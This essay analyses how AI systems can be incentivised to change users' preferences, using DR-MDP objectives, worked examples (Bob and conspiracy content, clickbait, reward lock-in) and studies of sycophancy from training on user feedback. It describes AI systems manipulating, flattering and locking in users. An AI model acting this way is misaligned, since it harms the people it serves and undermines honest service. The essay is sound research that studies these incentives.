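Writing the objective in this form makes it easier to see a problem that is not obvious from its motive. Suppose new friends have a 20% chance of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the start, whatever the AI does. At every later step, the schedule gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 for leaving him alone and −0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = −60 for showing him the content, so the AI leaves him alone even when it can see that he has changed without its help. Whether the AI respects a natural change depends on how likely the change was beforehand, not on whether it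 happened. To fix this, the designer would have to model what would have happened to this particular Bob, as in the counterfactual agent of Armstrong and colleagues.

Constrained real-time reward can be written as a constrained MDP with a single limit if the natural path of θ is certain, as it is in Bob's original example. The expected number of steps on which θ departs from that path must be at most zero. Limits in a constrained MDP usually hold only on average, but the number of departures can't be negative, so an average of zero means that θ never departs from the path.

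If the natural path is random, the AI has to match the probability of every possible path. With two cognitive states and twenty steps, there are more than half a million paths. Even if the AI matches these probabilities, it can still change which people are affected. If a third of users would have become conspiracy theorists anyway, the AI could prevent the change in some people and cause it in an equal number of others. Taken literally, the paper's definition also ignores the cognitive state that the last step produces, so the AI could end an interaction with clickbait, although the paper's solution to its own clickbait example assumes that it can't.

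Myopic reward is easy to write down, but it can be hard to tell whether a real system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system, recording the results and retraining the predictor amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. With accurate enough predictions, the system converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose. They add that changing audiences and other steps in real recommenders may weaken this effect.

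A designer can find a ParetoUD policy by solving a constrained MDP. The designer gives every reward function a positive weight and maximises the weighted sum of their expected totals, while keeping each function's expected total at least as high as it would be under inaction. No other policy that meets this constraint can dominate the solution, because a dominating policy would have a higher weighted sum. The weights affect only which undominated policy the AI follows.

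Improving on a baseline for every objective also has a precedent. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends a method that safely improves a policy using recorded data. The method considers only changes whose benefit can be predicted accurately from that data, and the extension applies its guarantee to each objective separately.

### Which objectives compare one self with another?

Defenders of the real-time objective have to assume that the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale. Some alternative objectives need the same assumption.

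The final reward objective compares a total from natural Bob's reward function with a total from influenced Bob's. Over three steps, never influencing him earns 30 and always influencing him earns 300. If influenced Bob's scores are divided by 20, the 300 becomes 15 and the objective favors leaving him alone. The natural shifts and constrained real-time objectives have the same problem whenever the person would have changed without the AI, because they add up scores from different selves. The initial, privileged and myopic objectives and the ParetoUD test avoid it because they compare policies using one reward function at a time.

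All the objectives except the myopic one add up scores over time. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being in 1986. If Griffin is right, we have a reason to doubt the real-time objective, but not to prefer most of its rivals.

Refusing to compare selves also has a drawback, as Charlie's case shows. Under ParetoUD, his target should be raised to three, because drinking two units scores higher than drinking one under all his possible reward functions. But his daily score, measured by the reward function he has at the time, falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess. Under the real-time objective, Charlie should be left alone, and here its defenders seem to have the better case.

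### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks when a government may nudge people into decisions that will change their values. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time, full information and no irrational habits of thought. As with final reward, a nudge can pass this test because it changed the values people use to judge it.

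An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after. For a single decision, this is very close to unambiguous desirability. Pettigrew rejects it because of a case called Unhappy Parent, in which someone without children is deciding whether to adopt:

| Who is judging | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The person before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| The person after adopting | 8 | 12 |

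The parent self and the child-free self both prefer parenthood. But the parent rates their life at only 12, while someone who stayed child-free would go on rating theirs at 120. Pettigrew concludes that it would be wrong to nudge this person to adopt, but ParetoUD would recommend the nudge if staying child-free is treated as inaction.

Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes an alternative. People making a decision should rate each possible future by a weighted average of the ratings that their selves in that future would give it. Pettigrew calls these averages global utilities. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, parenthood gets ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free gets 120. A nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

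This average can also be written as an MDP if the weights are fixed. Besides the running totals y_θ, the MDP's state has to include W_θ, the total weight of the moments the person has spent in cognitive state θ, for each θ. The reward at the end is Σ_θ W_θ y_θ.

Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test, but note that he applies it to global utilities. The difference matters because, without global utilities, their condition generalises the version of the test that Pettigrew rejects.

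But global utilities again require comparisons between selves. In the Happy Parent case, a person at first rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but after adopting would rate them at 4 and 128. With the same weights, parenthood gets 38 and staying child-free gets 12, so a nudge towards parenthood passes Pettigrew's test even though the person currently prefers to stay child-free.

Bob's case has the same structure. Suppose each Bob rates the whole interaction by his three-step total. Always influencing him scores ¾ × (−300) + ¼ × 300 = −150, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so it fails the test. It would pass if influenced Bob gave the content more than 340 a step.

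Influence can pass the test even when both selves oppose it, as in the earlier variant where influenced Bob gives every action a higher score. Influencing him scores ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 99 = 31.5, and leaving him alone scores 10.

Both of this Bob's selves oppose a change that would raise his ratings, whereas both of the Unhappy Parent's selves want a change that would lower the parent's ratings. ParetoUD follows the shared preference in each case, and Pettigrew's test follows the ratings. Many people would want the AI to cause neither change. A designer could arrange this by requiring a policy to pass both tests, but the combined test would be even more cautious than ParetoUD and would still need a common scale.

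Pettigrew's account can also protect Bob, because people may give no weight to a later self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one in whom they don't recognise themselves. This protection depends on Bob's weights, which someone has to infer from what he says and from his past choices. Many people have never set such weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that they would set weights that favour it, and accepts that this knowledge is hard to get.

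Carroll and colleagues also object that people's plans may become inconsistent if they reset their weights at every decision, as in Pitis's example of the procrastinator. Their other objection is that Bob's present ratings may already include how much he cares about his future selves, in which case it isn't clear what the separate weights add.

### How often would ParetoUD recommend doing nothing?

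ParetoUD needs neither weights nor a common scale. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, which would make it trivial. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong, because inaction always passes the desirability test but another policy that passes may dominate it.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career and rules out inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that many cases will be less favourable. If every action harms some self, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

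A less obvious problem is that selves the AI would never create can still have a veto. Suppose the AI could also persuade Taylor that being stuck is the best way to live. That self would be reachable, and its reward function would rate both careers below being stuck, so ParetoUD would no longer allow the AI to encourage either. Giving the AI an action it will never use can therefore rule out a good option, and a more persuasive AI will usually face more vetoes.

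### What counts as doing nothing?

The natural shifts objective, the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD all depend on the inaction policy. A fitness app can send nothing, but a news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show ordinary news by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

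Studies of social media have compared a platform's algorithm with a newest-first feed, other recommenders, random recommendations or no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who stopped using Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study measured the effect of the whole platform, so it can't show how much of that effect a newest-first feed would also have had.

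The choice of baseline can reverse an objective's recommendation. Suppose Bob's current feed shows him conspiracy content at every step, and the operator treats that as inaction. Influenced Bob's function gives this policy 300 over three steps, more than any other policy, so ParetoUD recommends continuing. So does the constrained real-time objective, because it now requires Bob to follow the path on which he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The natural shifts objective leaves him alone for one step and then shows him the content. Each objective favors the status quo that the designer chose, even if an earlier system created it by manipulating people.

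Carroll and colleagues reply that designers should be even more careful about influence when inaction is hard to define. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't provide the baseline these three objectives need.

### What a common language adds

A designer who is sure of the objective can use the older model and will often need less information. The real-time and myopic objectives, for example, need each self's scores only for the steps that self lives through. The DR-MDP is most useful while the designer is still choosing, because it allows all eight objectives to be tried on the same person. Carroll and colleagues' solutions for Bob, who starts out natural, and for Charlie are:

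| Objective | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | influence him | leave him alone |
| Final | influence him | leave him alone |
| Initial | leave him alone | raise his target to three |
| Privileged | depends on the function chosen | raise his target to three or four, depending on the function |
| Natural shifts | leave him alone | raise his target to three |
| Constrained real-time | leave him alone | leave him alone |
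| Myopic | leave him alone | no preference |
| ParetoUD | leave him alone | raise his target to three |

The objectives that lead the AI to influence Bob lead it to leave Charlie alone, and most of the others lead it to make Charlie anxious. The myopic objective scores the AI's options for Charlie equally because what the AI does today affects only how much he drinks later. Only constrained real-time reward requires the AI to leave both men alone, and it does so by ruling out all influence, including the kind that people want from a tutor or a therapist.

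The DR-MDP includes the −5 that Charlie gives the result once his target has risen, which an MDP for the initial reward objective alone would omit. But the DR-MDP also requires estimates of every self's scores, including many that the chosen objective will never use.

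## Which alignment problems appear only when the AI can change the reward function?

Estimating every self's scores is worth the effort only if a simpler model would hide something important. Such a model might hide five problems. An AI may make people easier to satisfy, or stop them from changing their minds. It may turn them against the goal it is pursuing for them. It may influence them only when it plans a certain distance ahead. It may also leave them content with something their earlier selves would have called manipulation.

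### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened without the AI. They build up the definition in three steps:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}), under the inaction policy π_noop.
- A policy π influences the reward if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

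Because the definition says "every", there is no incentive if even one of the best policies leaves the person's path as it was, although the AI might happen to choose one that changes it. The sequence stops just before θ_H, the state that the last action produces. Read literally, the definition implies that an AI planning one step ahead can never influence anyone, yet the paper treats one-step clickbait as influence. It makes more sense to count θ_H too.

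None of this asks why the AI changes the person. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a test that does, based on causal influence diagrams. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts change the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine the clicks. Imagine that the recommender could choose a post purely for its effect on opinions, with everything else staying as it was. If that choice would make a difference to the clicks, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. In general, there is one on a variable X if, for all optimal policies,

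E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total utility and U_{X_d} is what it would be if X alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision d. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains why the first half of the path is necessary: an older definition had also counted variables that the agent would like to control but can't.

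Side effects don't count as control incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI rewarded only for acting randomly. Its best policy picks actions by chance, so it would show Bob conspiracy content about half the time. His path then differs from the natural one under every optimal policy, which meets their definition. But Bob's frame of mind doesn't affect the AI's reward, so there is no control incentive.

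Carroll and colleagues' definition therefore covers more side effects, but a control incentive can also exist when the AI leaves the person alone. In Bob's original case, run over two steps with the real-time objective, the best policy never influences him and earns 10 at each step, or 20 in total. If the AI left him alone at the first step but he began the second step influenced anyway, it would show him the content and finish with 110. That difference makes his cognitive state worth controlling, even though the AI's best available policy doesn't change it. A control incentive therefore shows that the AI could gain from a change in the person's cognitive state, while an influence incentive shows that the AI will change that state if it optimises successfully.

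### Taking the model apart

To find out whether a problem needs the full DR-MDP, one can remove one feature at a time:

- With θ exogenous, every self still scores every step, but nothing the AI does affects which self comes next.
- Without cross-evaluation, the AI can still change θ, but each step has only the score of the self who lives through it. This is the factored MDP under the real-time objective.
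- Without θ in the state, only the state of the world and a single reward function remain.

A model can predict what the AI does without containing any evidence that somebody would object to it, so it helps to consider the two separately.

### Making people easier to satisfy

If one version of a person gives higher scores than another, an AI that maximises real-time reward may try to produce the more generous version. Carroll and colleagues prove that it always will, over a long enough horizon, in a setting they call a 2-reward DR-MDP. In this setting, transitions are deterministic and the person starts with the first of two possible reward functions. A particular action in some reachable state permanently switches the person to the second.

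Let r̄ be the long-run average real-time reward per step. Theorem 1 shows that if some policy earns a higher r̄ after the switch than any policy can earn without it, by more than some margin ε > 0, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once H is large enough. This holds because the switch takes a limited number of steps, so the AI can lose only a limited amount of reward while making it. Afterwards the AI earns over ε more per step on average than it could without the switch, and the accumulated gain eventually exceeds that loss.

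The margin can be small. Suppose that seeing the content once changes Bob for good, and that influenced Bob gives it 11 instead of 100. Over H steps, never influencing him yields a total reward of 10H, while always influencing him yields −100 + 11(H − 1), which is larger once H exceeds 111. An app that acts once a day reaches that point in less than four months. However strongly natural Bob objects to the first exposure, always influencing him yields more reward over a long enough horizon.

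The incentive can disappear if the theorem's assumptions don't hold. If Bob recovered on his own after fifty steps under influence, the AI would lose 110 points on each conversion and gain back only 50. Discounting can also remove the incentive. With γ = 0.9, one extra point at every later step is worth only 9 points at the start, and γ would have to be above 0.991 to make up for the 110-point loss. Carroll and colleagues prove nothing about larger sets of reward functions or random transitions. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the change is bad, since a tutor who teaches a pupil to enjoy algebra satisfies the same condition.

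Making θ exogenous removes this problem. Removing cross-evaluation does not, because natural Bob and influenced Bob each score only the steps they live through, and the theorem compares those scores. An MDP with the user in the state is enough to produce the problem. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described one four years before the DR-MDP. The paper studies changes in an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes, and it simulates a news recommender with no cross-evaluation. The state includes how interested each type of user is in each type of article and how loyal each type is to the service. Showing an article on a topic raises the user's interest in that topic. The recommender's score depends on predicting clicks, so it can improve either by predicting better or by making users more predictable.

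Unlike a DR-MDP of one person, that model also covers the case where a recommender raises its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's preferences.

Cross-evaluation is needed to detect when every version of the person would rather have been left alone. In the earlier variant where influenced Bob gives every action a higher score, both Bobs rank inaction first, but the real-time objective still favours influence. To see that they agree, we need each Bob's opinion of steps that only the other lives through. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect this agreement, though they accept that someone could instead conclude that unanimity among selves is not enough to settle what the AI should do.

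Leaving θ out of the model doesn't prevent the behaviour either. The policy "always show the content" requires no knowledge of Bob's frame of mind. A system that tries whole policies over ten steps in Bob's original case and keeps the one with the higher total will keep this policy, which totals 800 rather than 100, even if its designers never considered that he could change.

### Reward lock-in

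Writers on the long-term future use "value lock-in" to mean the danger that advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values. Carroll and colleagues apply the term to one person during one interaction. Suppose Bob starts out influenced and would return to his natural state after one step if the AI did nothing. Under the initial reward objective, the AI judges every step by the reward function Bob has at the start, so it shows him the content at every step and he never recovers. If he became natural by chance, the AI would change him back, regardless of what he wanted by then. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because he would still want the content while influenced.

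The AI locks Bob in only as a side effect, because influenced Bob's reward function rewards the content itself, whoever sees it. In the cooking game, the robot has a use for lock-in, because every onion the player delivers moves θ, their liking for onions, halfway towards 1. Suppose the player starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates and the score, and wanders into a far corner of the kitchen. The player has nothing to do there and could carry an onion back with almost no loss. That delivery would raise θ to ½, and the player would then want to spend more time on onions, for which the initial reward function gives no bonus. The robot therefore blocks the player's way, and the player never comes to like onions.

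Krueger and colleagues warn in a footnote that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be able to change their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence.

Something similar to lock-in remains possible when θ is exogenous. A sophisticated discounter can make a binding commitment that lets today's reward function govern a later self. This is cross-evaluation without any influence on who that self will be, so the later self can still object. Lock-in requires control over θ because it prevents a self that would object from existing.

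A factored MDP without cross-evaluation still predicts that the AI will keep Bob influenced, because each step with the content scores 100 in real time. Natural Bob would score each of those steps −100, but he never lives through another step, so his scores are never recorded. In a model without θ, the only reward function is influenced Bob's, so his preferences appear stable and well satisfied.

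### The reluctant poet

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In Parfit's example of the poet, the ambitious Derek can get what he wants most only after he has stopped wanting it. An AI that plans once, using Derek's initial reward function, therefore keeps him writing long after he has come to hate it.

This can get arbitrarily bad for Derek. If unhappy Derek gave −1,000 for each step as a poet, the real-time total over six steps would fall from −50 to −5,000. The ambitious function would still give 50, and the AI would act the same way.

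Removing the AI's motive to change him doesn't help either. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into a robust part, s, and a "delicate" part, z. Delicate variables, such as a user's political views, are hard for designers to specify a reward for and easy for an agent to harm through deliberate manipulation. The agent evaluates each action by the return it would bring if z took the values it would have had under a default action. The action can't affect the z used in this calculation, so the control incentive on z disappears.

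If Bob's cognitive state is the delicate part and the default is to do nothing, the method protects him. The AI calculates reward as if he were natural, so showing him the content scores −100 and the AI leaves him alone. The method fails with Derek because the AI calculates reward as if he were still ambitious, so each step as a poet scores 10 and the AI encourages him.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their agent may still affect z systematically as a side effect. They therefore also require z to be "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable z to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. Derek's ambition is not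 stable, because fulfilling it destroys it. One such example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

The poet example requires both endogenous change and cross-evaluation. If θ followed a fixed schedule, the AI could still keep Derek writing after he stopped liking poetry, but it couldn't be the cause. If each step were scored only by the self who lives through it, the AI would leave Derek alone, because encouraging him would total −50 and doing nothing would total 0. Those totals leave out ambitious Derek's 10 points for being a poet, because Derek is never ambitious and a poet at the same time.

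The behaviour returns in the simplest model, an ordinary MDP without θ. If being a poet earns 10 in this model, the optimal policy is to encourage Derek, for a total reward of 50. That 10 is a cross-evaluation, but the model doesn't record whose evaluation it is, so it doesn't show that the man who gave the score and the man living the life disagree.

### Influence that pays only at some horizons

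Researchers have given conflicting advice on how far ahead an AI should plan if its designers want to keep it from influencing the reward function. Krueger and colleagues recommend short horizons, while a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender suggested that longer ones could reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects. A longer horizon lets the AI carry out plans that need more steps, and it gives the gains from influence more time to exceed the reward given up to achieve it. It can also lead the AI to account for later losses that a shorter horizon would leave out.

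Clickbait illustrates the last of these. Suppose a trusting user gives 5 to ordinary news and 8 to clickbait. One piece of clickbait leaves the user permanently disillusioned, and from then on they give 1 to news and 0 to clickbait. If the AI replans at every step, its real-time total over ten steps depends on how far ahead it looks:

| How far the AI looks ahead | What it shows | Real-time total |
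|---|---|---|
| 1 step | clickbait once, then ordinary news | 17 |
| 2 steps or more | ordinary news throughout | 50 |

The AI that looks further ahead always plans to end with clickbait, because at the last step clickbait earns 8 and the alternative earns 5. But it replans before reaching that step, so it never shows clickbait. An AI that planned all ten steps once and followed that plan would show clickbait at the end, for a total reward of 53.

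Other kinds of influence increase the AI's total reward only over intermediate planning horizons. The paper gives no story for one of its constructed examples, but it would fit an AI that talks someone into a craze they dislike at first, come to love, and slowly tire of. The AI's first action commits it to one of two policies. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Promoting the craze gives −10 at each of the first two steps. By then the person's reward function has changed, and each later step t (counting from zero) gives 11 − t.

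| Horizon, H | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

For H above 2, the right-hand column equals −½H² + (23/2)H − 41, which exceeds H only from H = 6 to H = 15. (The paper's summary of the example gives the later reward as 10 − t, which would narrow the range to 7 to 12, but its worked sums use 11 − t.) At H = 1 the AI can't change the person at all. So as the horizon grows, influencing the person is first impossible, then possible but suboptimal, then optimal, then suboptimal again.

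In another constructed case, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to see this in practice, but they do expect different kinds of influence in the same product to depend on the horizon in different ways. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it optimal to form habits in its users.

Nor does choosing a short horizon guarantee that the AI will behave as if it had one. Krueger and colleagues test this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action:

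| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so an agent that cares only about the current step should defect. Yet Q-learning with a discount factor of zero went on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experiences defecting after it has just defected, which gives −½, and cooperating after it has just cooperated, which gives 0. It therefore learns a higher value for cooperating. In the paper's terms, the long-term incentive was always present, and this way of learning revealed it although the designers meant to keep it hidden.

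None of these horizon effects depends on cross-evaluation. In both the clickbait and craze examples, each step is scored by the self who lives through it, so a factored MDP reproduces every total above. If θ is exogenous, the AI cannot influence it at any horizon.

### A satisfied user whom an earlier self would call manipulated

In a darker version of Alice's story, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Carroll and colleagues stress that her satisfaction is real, and that the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified by the outcome.

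Bob's case shows where the evidence of a problem lies if the AI is careful. Suppose it can start with milder content, which natural Bob rather likes and scores at 11, but which turns him into influenced Bob all the same. The AI shows him the mild content once and the conspiracy content twice:

| Who is judging | Step 1, mild | Step 2, conspiracy | Step 3, conspiracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
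| Bob as he is at each step | 11 | 100 | 100 | 211 |
| Natural Bob | 11 | −100 | −100 | −189 |

If the AI left Bob alone, his total reward would be 30, whether scored by natural Bob's function or in real time. In the first row, Bob is happy at every step. A designer who removed cross-evaluation would have only that row and would find no complaints in it. If Bob's friends had changed his views instead, natural Bob would still dislike what Bob later watched, but the AI wouldn't have manipulated him.

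A causal diagram can reveal a possible problem without the second row, because it shows a path from the content through Bob's opinions to the reward. The same path would exist for a good tutor, however, so the diagram can't show whether the earlier self would object. The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose for their recommender also uses cross-evaluation. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model, which must predict what the original user would click on, without any change in opinion from earlier posts. This prediction is natural Bob's evaluation of the posts shown to influenced Bob. They suggest estimating it by training the model on posts offered one at a time.

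### Is "only" the right word?

The results of removing each feature are as follows. "Objection" means the cross-evaluation that would reveal the problem.

| Problem | θ exogenous | No cross-evaluation | No θ in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making people easier to satisfy | disappears | behaviour remains, without the other self's objection | model can't predict it |
| Reward lock-in | later self is overruled but still exists | behaviour remains, without the objection | Bob's AI behaves the same and seems to serve him well |
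| The reluctant poet | disappears | disappears | behaviour remains and looks like success |
| Influence at some horizons | disappears | remains in full | model can't predict it |
| A satisfied but manipulated user | selves disagree, but the AI isn't the cause | behaviour remains, without the objection | model can't predict it |

"Only" is too strong for making people easier to satisfy and for the horizon effects. They require that the AI can change the user, and any MDP with the user in its state can represent that. The other three problems need both endogenous change and cross-evaluation, but mostly so that we can diagnose them. An ordinary MDP can reproduce the best policy for any objective on a DR-MDP, so no behaviour is unique to DR-MDPs. But an ordinary MDP may not represent the disagreement between the AI's score and the judgment of a self whom the AI has changed, prevented from existing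 or overruled.

To check whether its product is making users easier to please, a company needs records of how users change and the ratings they give at the time. To detect lock-in or manipulation that leaves people content, it also has to ask people about futures in which they would think differently.

### Preferences about change, and selves nobody can reach

A DR-MDP also omits some of what people would object to, because its reward functions can't directly score a change of cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues mention that R_θ(s, a, s′) can score the change if the world state s contains enough information to identify θ.

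The objective determines how much Bob's preference not to be influenced counts, even when his reward function includes it. Suppose natural Bob assigns an extra reward of −500 to becoming influenced. Under the real-time objective, always influencing him yields −600 + 100(H − 1), which exceeds the 10H from never influencing him once the horizon H is at least eight steps. His explicit wish not to change raises that threshold by only five steps. Under the initial reward objective, the same wish would count in full.

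Preferences about preferences can also change. The economist George, whose 2001 theory Carroll and colleagues summarise, argues that they usually stay the same while ordinary preferences change, and that welfare judgements remain possible as long as the two don't change together. The theory fits a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes they didn't well, but it doesn't fit Influenced Bob if he is glad to have changed.

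The formalism also considers only the selves that some policy could bring about. Many people would rather defer to a self they will never be, one who knew more, thought faster and was closer to the person they hoped to become. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition" would have an AI serve the wishes of people idealised roughly this way. A designer can add an unreachable θ to the model, but most of the eight objectives would never use it. The privileged reward objective could adopt it as the correct function, and ParetoUD would give it a veto. For example, all Charlie's reachable selves prefer frightening him into drinking more to inaction. A Charlie who fully understood what the anxiety would do to him might prefer inaction, and ParetoUD would then rule out frightening him.

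R_θ is the output of a reward-learning technique, and nobody can apply such a technique to a version of Charlie who will never exist. The designer would therefore have to supply his scores.

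## Do trained systems influence people as the model predicts?

Carroll and colleagues predict that an AI trained to earn high scores from people will change those people whenever doing so raises its scores enough. A full test would need to show both that the system changes what real people want and that its training rewarded it for doing so. Experiments so far support these claims separately. Several trials show AI systems influencing real people, but nobody is known to have trained those systems to cause the changes. The clearest cases in which training rewarded influence come from experiments with simulated users.

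Two simpler models could also explain many of the results. People's reward functions may drift on their own, so that θ is exogenous, or people may have one fixed reward function that their clicks and ratings measure inaccurately. Randomly assigning people to different systems controls for drift, which affects every group alike, but does not correct the measurement error.

### Training on real users' approval

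Researchers at Meta have come closest to a direct test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot give to about one reply in a thousand. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. Users got one of three versions at random:

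| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The objective was in effect myopic. Training scored each reply only by the predicted reaction to that reply, so it didn't reward the chatbot for changing what a user would like next week. It did reward saying goodbye, as the last column shows. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear.

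A fixed reward function and a misleading click explain the goodbyes, and also the extra hearts if users had always liked cheerful replies. Han and colleagues measured how often users gave hearts, which doesn't show whether the chatbot had changed their tastes. To test that, the researchers could have given the same users the old version again and checked whether they now reacted to it differently.

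GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, provides a less controlled example. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. The ratings may therefore have caused only part of the sycophancy. Here too, a stable liking for praise among users would be enough to explain the behavior.

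People reward flattery. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies. The ratings that companies train on also favor agreement, though weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and rejected replies in three datasets. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral claims it was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the margin depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what the researchers ask them.

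Sycophancy can also arise without human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model to please an AI judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training. A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded it for changing anyone.

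### Influence that nobody trained for

A ten-minute chat with an AI can shift which values people say matter to them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The others first read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. All three chat groups then prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the readers did, by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. The difference was close to zero on the next task, which participants did without the AI.

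Random assignment rules out drift as the cause. Nothing in the study suggests that training rewarded any of the models for making users more self-interested, and their instructions discouraged persuasion. The quick recovery is consistent with a person's values staying the same while a conversation makes some of them more salient. This would still count as a change in θ in a DR-MDP, as it does for the hungry shopper.

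Longer contact with an AI can change what people expect from each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. One group used no AI, and the others discussed personal problems every other day with an AI prompted to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The gap between how inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, on a seven-point scale.

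This first result can be explained without a change in the reward function. People may always have wanted to feel understood and found out that the AI was good at it. Another result is harder to explain that way. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with others. If their conversations with friends were as good as before, they had begun to rate equally good conversations lower, which is a change in R_θ. But the effect is small, and the study had no record of those conversations, so it can't rule out that they got worse.

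In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trained on such choices would reward flattery. But the choices reflect what people liked after a few short conversations, so the incentive to flatter would exist even if flattery never changed anyone.

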